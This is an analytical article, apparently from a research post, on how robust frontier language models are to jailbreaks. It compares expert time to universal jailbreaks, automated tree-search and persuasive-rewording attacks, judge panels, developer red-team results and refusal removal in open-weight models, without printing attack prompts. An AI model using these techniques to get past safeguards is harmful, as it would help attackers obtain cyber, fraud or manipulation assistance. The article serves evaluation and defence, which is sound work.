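In 2026, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

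The six-hour result is not directly comparable with the seven hours of a year earlier, because the earlier test concerned biology, which developers defend most heavily. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Six hours for cyberattacks therefore suggests that strong protection has begun to spread beyond biology, at least at OpenAI. Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

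### Three Claude models under similar attacks

Expert time gives one number per system. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried to measure the remaining failures in more detail. The study first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later version added Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. An open-weight model that no longer refused harmful requests wrote the attacks without help from human experts, starting from 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm.

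All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the first, a tree search, the attacking model rewrote its prompts based on the target's answers. In the second, the attacking model reworded each request once to make it more persuasive. A first scorer flagged apparent successes, which five language models from five companies then reviewed. A jailbreak counted if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. The table shows success rates as a share of all requests, except in the last two rows, which exclude requests that got an empty reply.

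| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got a non-empty reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, non-empty replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rewording, non-empty replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 was more robust to jailbreaks than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less robust than either. Franco also ran 46,956 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates. These older methods had almost stopped working, with only 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5.

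The ranking depends somewhat on the judges, who called between 20 and 67 percent of the flagged answers harmful. Fable 5 did best no matter how many votes were required to confirm a jailbreak. But Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and better when three or more were required. People read only small samples of the answers. About a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with what looked like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge who read only the first lines would have missed them.

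A larger problem is that Franco changed the attacking model between the two rounds, from Qwen3-32B to the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The increase in success came mostly from persuasion, whereas Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both attacks about equally. This argument is weak because an attacker that writes better could easily help the persuasion attack more. A persuasive rewording gets one try, so its success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can recover from a poor first prompt.

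Anthropic's own tests provide some independent evidence that robustness declined. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that its policy experts found the model behind Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user called this an academic exercise. The decline is therefore probably real, but Franco's 18-fold increase in successful persuasion may well overstate it.

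### Strong in one domain and weak in another

The overall rates conceal large differences between kinds of harm. The table combines both attacks for three of Franco's ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |

Which model appears more robust depends on the category tested. Fable 5.1 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, but far less robust on crime and economic harm. The contrast is larger in narrower categories. Fable 5.1 gave no harmful answers to requests for help developing software exploits, but attacks succeeded on 45.6 percent of attempts in the psychological manipulation category.

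This pattern partly matches where Anthropic has placed its filters. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers should block, including malware and exploit development. These classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. Biology and cybersecurity get the strongest protection because the potential harm is greatest there. The UK AI Security Institute adds that developers may find it easier to defend a domain with few harmless uses, since they can block more requests without frustrating ordinary users.

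### What developers report

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 contains unusually detailed results from outside testers, mostly about cyberattacks.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
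| Gray Swan | Automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

In an internal test, Anthropic also let an automated attacker call the model up to 400 times per task, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. These results are compatible with Franco's, because Franco also found few failures in cybersecurity. Anthropic's results provide little evidence about fraud or manipulation.

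The testers' results also depended on what Anthropic counted as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classified one as permitted work. In the other ten, the testers obtained pieces of a task through requests that each looked harmless, and in four of those they got a working exploit after also using a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, but it doesn't report testing this.

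OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced these figures without giving the number of requests, the types of attack or the judge. The figures count refusals, so they don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers.

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new methods of safety training. For GPT-5.6, it had concentrated on safeguards outside the model, adding classifiers that read activations. These classifiers may help explain why FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol failed to refuse two fifths of the requests in OpenAI's tests. FAR.AI and OpenAI also used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

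OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two further checks for Astra's launch. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, and attacked the model with its latest automated red-teamers. The reruns can catch old faults that return, but they don't test resistance to new attacks.

Jailbreak figures from different companies are hard to compare. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Anthropic and OpenAI measured robustness differently. For example, Anthropic reported attack success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, which aren't comparable with single-attempt rates.

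### A jailbreak fixed without retraining the model

Robustness can also change between releases. In mid-2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The report prompted an export control directive, and customers lost access to the model for about two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic responded with a better classifier. The Decoder reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

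Jailbreak tests of Fable 5 run before and after this change would have given different results, mainly because of the classifier. The severity of the original failure is also debatable. Anthropic said that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, said it had collected eleven other Fable 5 jailbreaks before this one became public.

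Public jailbreak claims also need checking. When another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from that model, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek. On most interfaces, Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a tester can mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Anthropic has since proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools rates 0 overall. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate 0 today because every scanner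 detects it.

This is a sensible way to set priorities but a poor measure of progress, since the number of severe jailbreaks could fall simply because other tools became as capable. Anthropic's statement that it has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is also compatible with there being many less serious ones.

The rules for what a model may do have changed too. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block some searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards but allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It later allowed this for Fable 5.1 as well. Some behaviour that would have counted as a failure in June was therefore acceptable by September.

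### A sturdier model or a better filter

None of these robustness tests used evidence from the model's internals to separate improvements in the model from improvements in the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic use their activation classifiers to stop attacks, not to explain why one release resists attacks better than another.

A developer can separate the two by switching off the outer layers and repeating the test, which doesn't require reading activations. Anthropic does something similar with plain harmful requests in seven languages. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer with production filters off, first from the model alone and then from the model with the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai.

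| Model | No system prompt | With the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Without instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than Fable 5, but on Claude.ai the two models did equally well. A tester who used only the consumer product would have missed the decline. Anthropic grades these answers strictly. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often refused the exact request and then gave related details.

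Outside testers usually can't switch off a model's production filters, which makes Franco's results harder to interpret. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44 percent of attempts. When it did reply, tree search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, and says the study didn't model these filters. But models normally refuse in words, so a filter may have blocked those answers. Filtering could also explain why neither Fable model helped with exploit development, while Opus 4.8 did in 21.9 percent of attempts.

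Leaving out the empty replies doesn't fully solve this problem, because each model is then scored on a different set of requests. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most dangerous requests, its success rate of 9.7 percent was measured on milder requests than Opus 4.8's 10.1 percent, and the underlying model could be less robust than Opus 4.8.

### Why this is not a scaling law

Because so many things change between releases, comparing successive models can't show how robustness depends on size or capability. The best outside evidence on capability comes from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition to attack AI agents in a range of situations, run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan. The Institute compared each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of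 the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and the models also had different safety training, which could hide a stronger relationship between capability and robustness or create a false one. Still, if capability alone made models robust, Fable 5.1 should have resisted attacks better than Fable 5, since it is more capable on most of Anthropic's tests. The Institute and Davies both attribute the large improvements to the effort companies put into defences. That explanation fits the uneven results across domains and developers better than model size does.

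Failures have therefore become rarer where developers have invested, but skilled testers still find them. The improvement matters most against casual attackers, since someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet will now often fail to get help with a biological weapon from a well-defended model. Seven hours of work is a much smaller obstacle for a determined expert, or for anyone who gets the expert's jailbreak before the developer blocks it. The improvement is also easy to lose, as Fable 5.1's results suggest, so a robustness test of one release shouldn't replace a test of the next.

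### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Most of the progress has been in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Users of an open-weight model can edit out its refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did, and switch off any separate filter. The developer can't repair a copy once someone has downloaded it. A summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Removing refusals has become ordinary enough that both attacking models in Franco's study were open Qwen models without them.

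For an attacker who can run an open model, the model's capability matters far more than its original resistance to jailbreaks. Open models are not far behind closed ones in capability. In July 2026, the Institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

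The safeguards on a closed model therefore protect against misuse of a capability mainly until an open model acquires it. Defenders can use this period, which the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A buffer of a few months is valuable, but it is much shorter than readers might expect from the increase in the time experts need to jailbreak models.

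Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of open models by removing it from the training data. The Institute tested this in open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective. However, the protection didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning.
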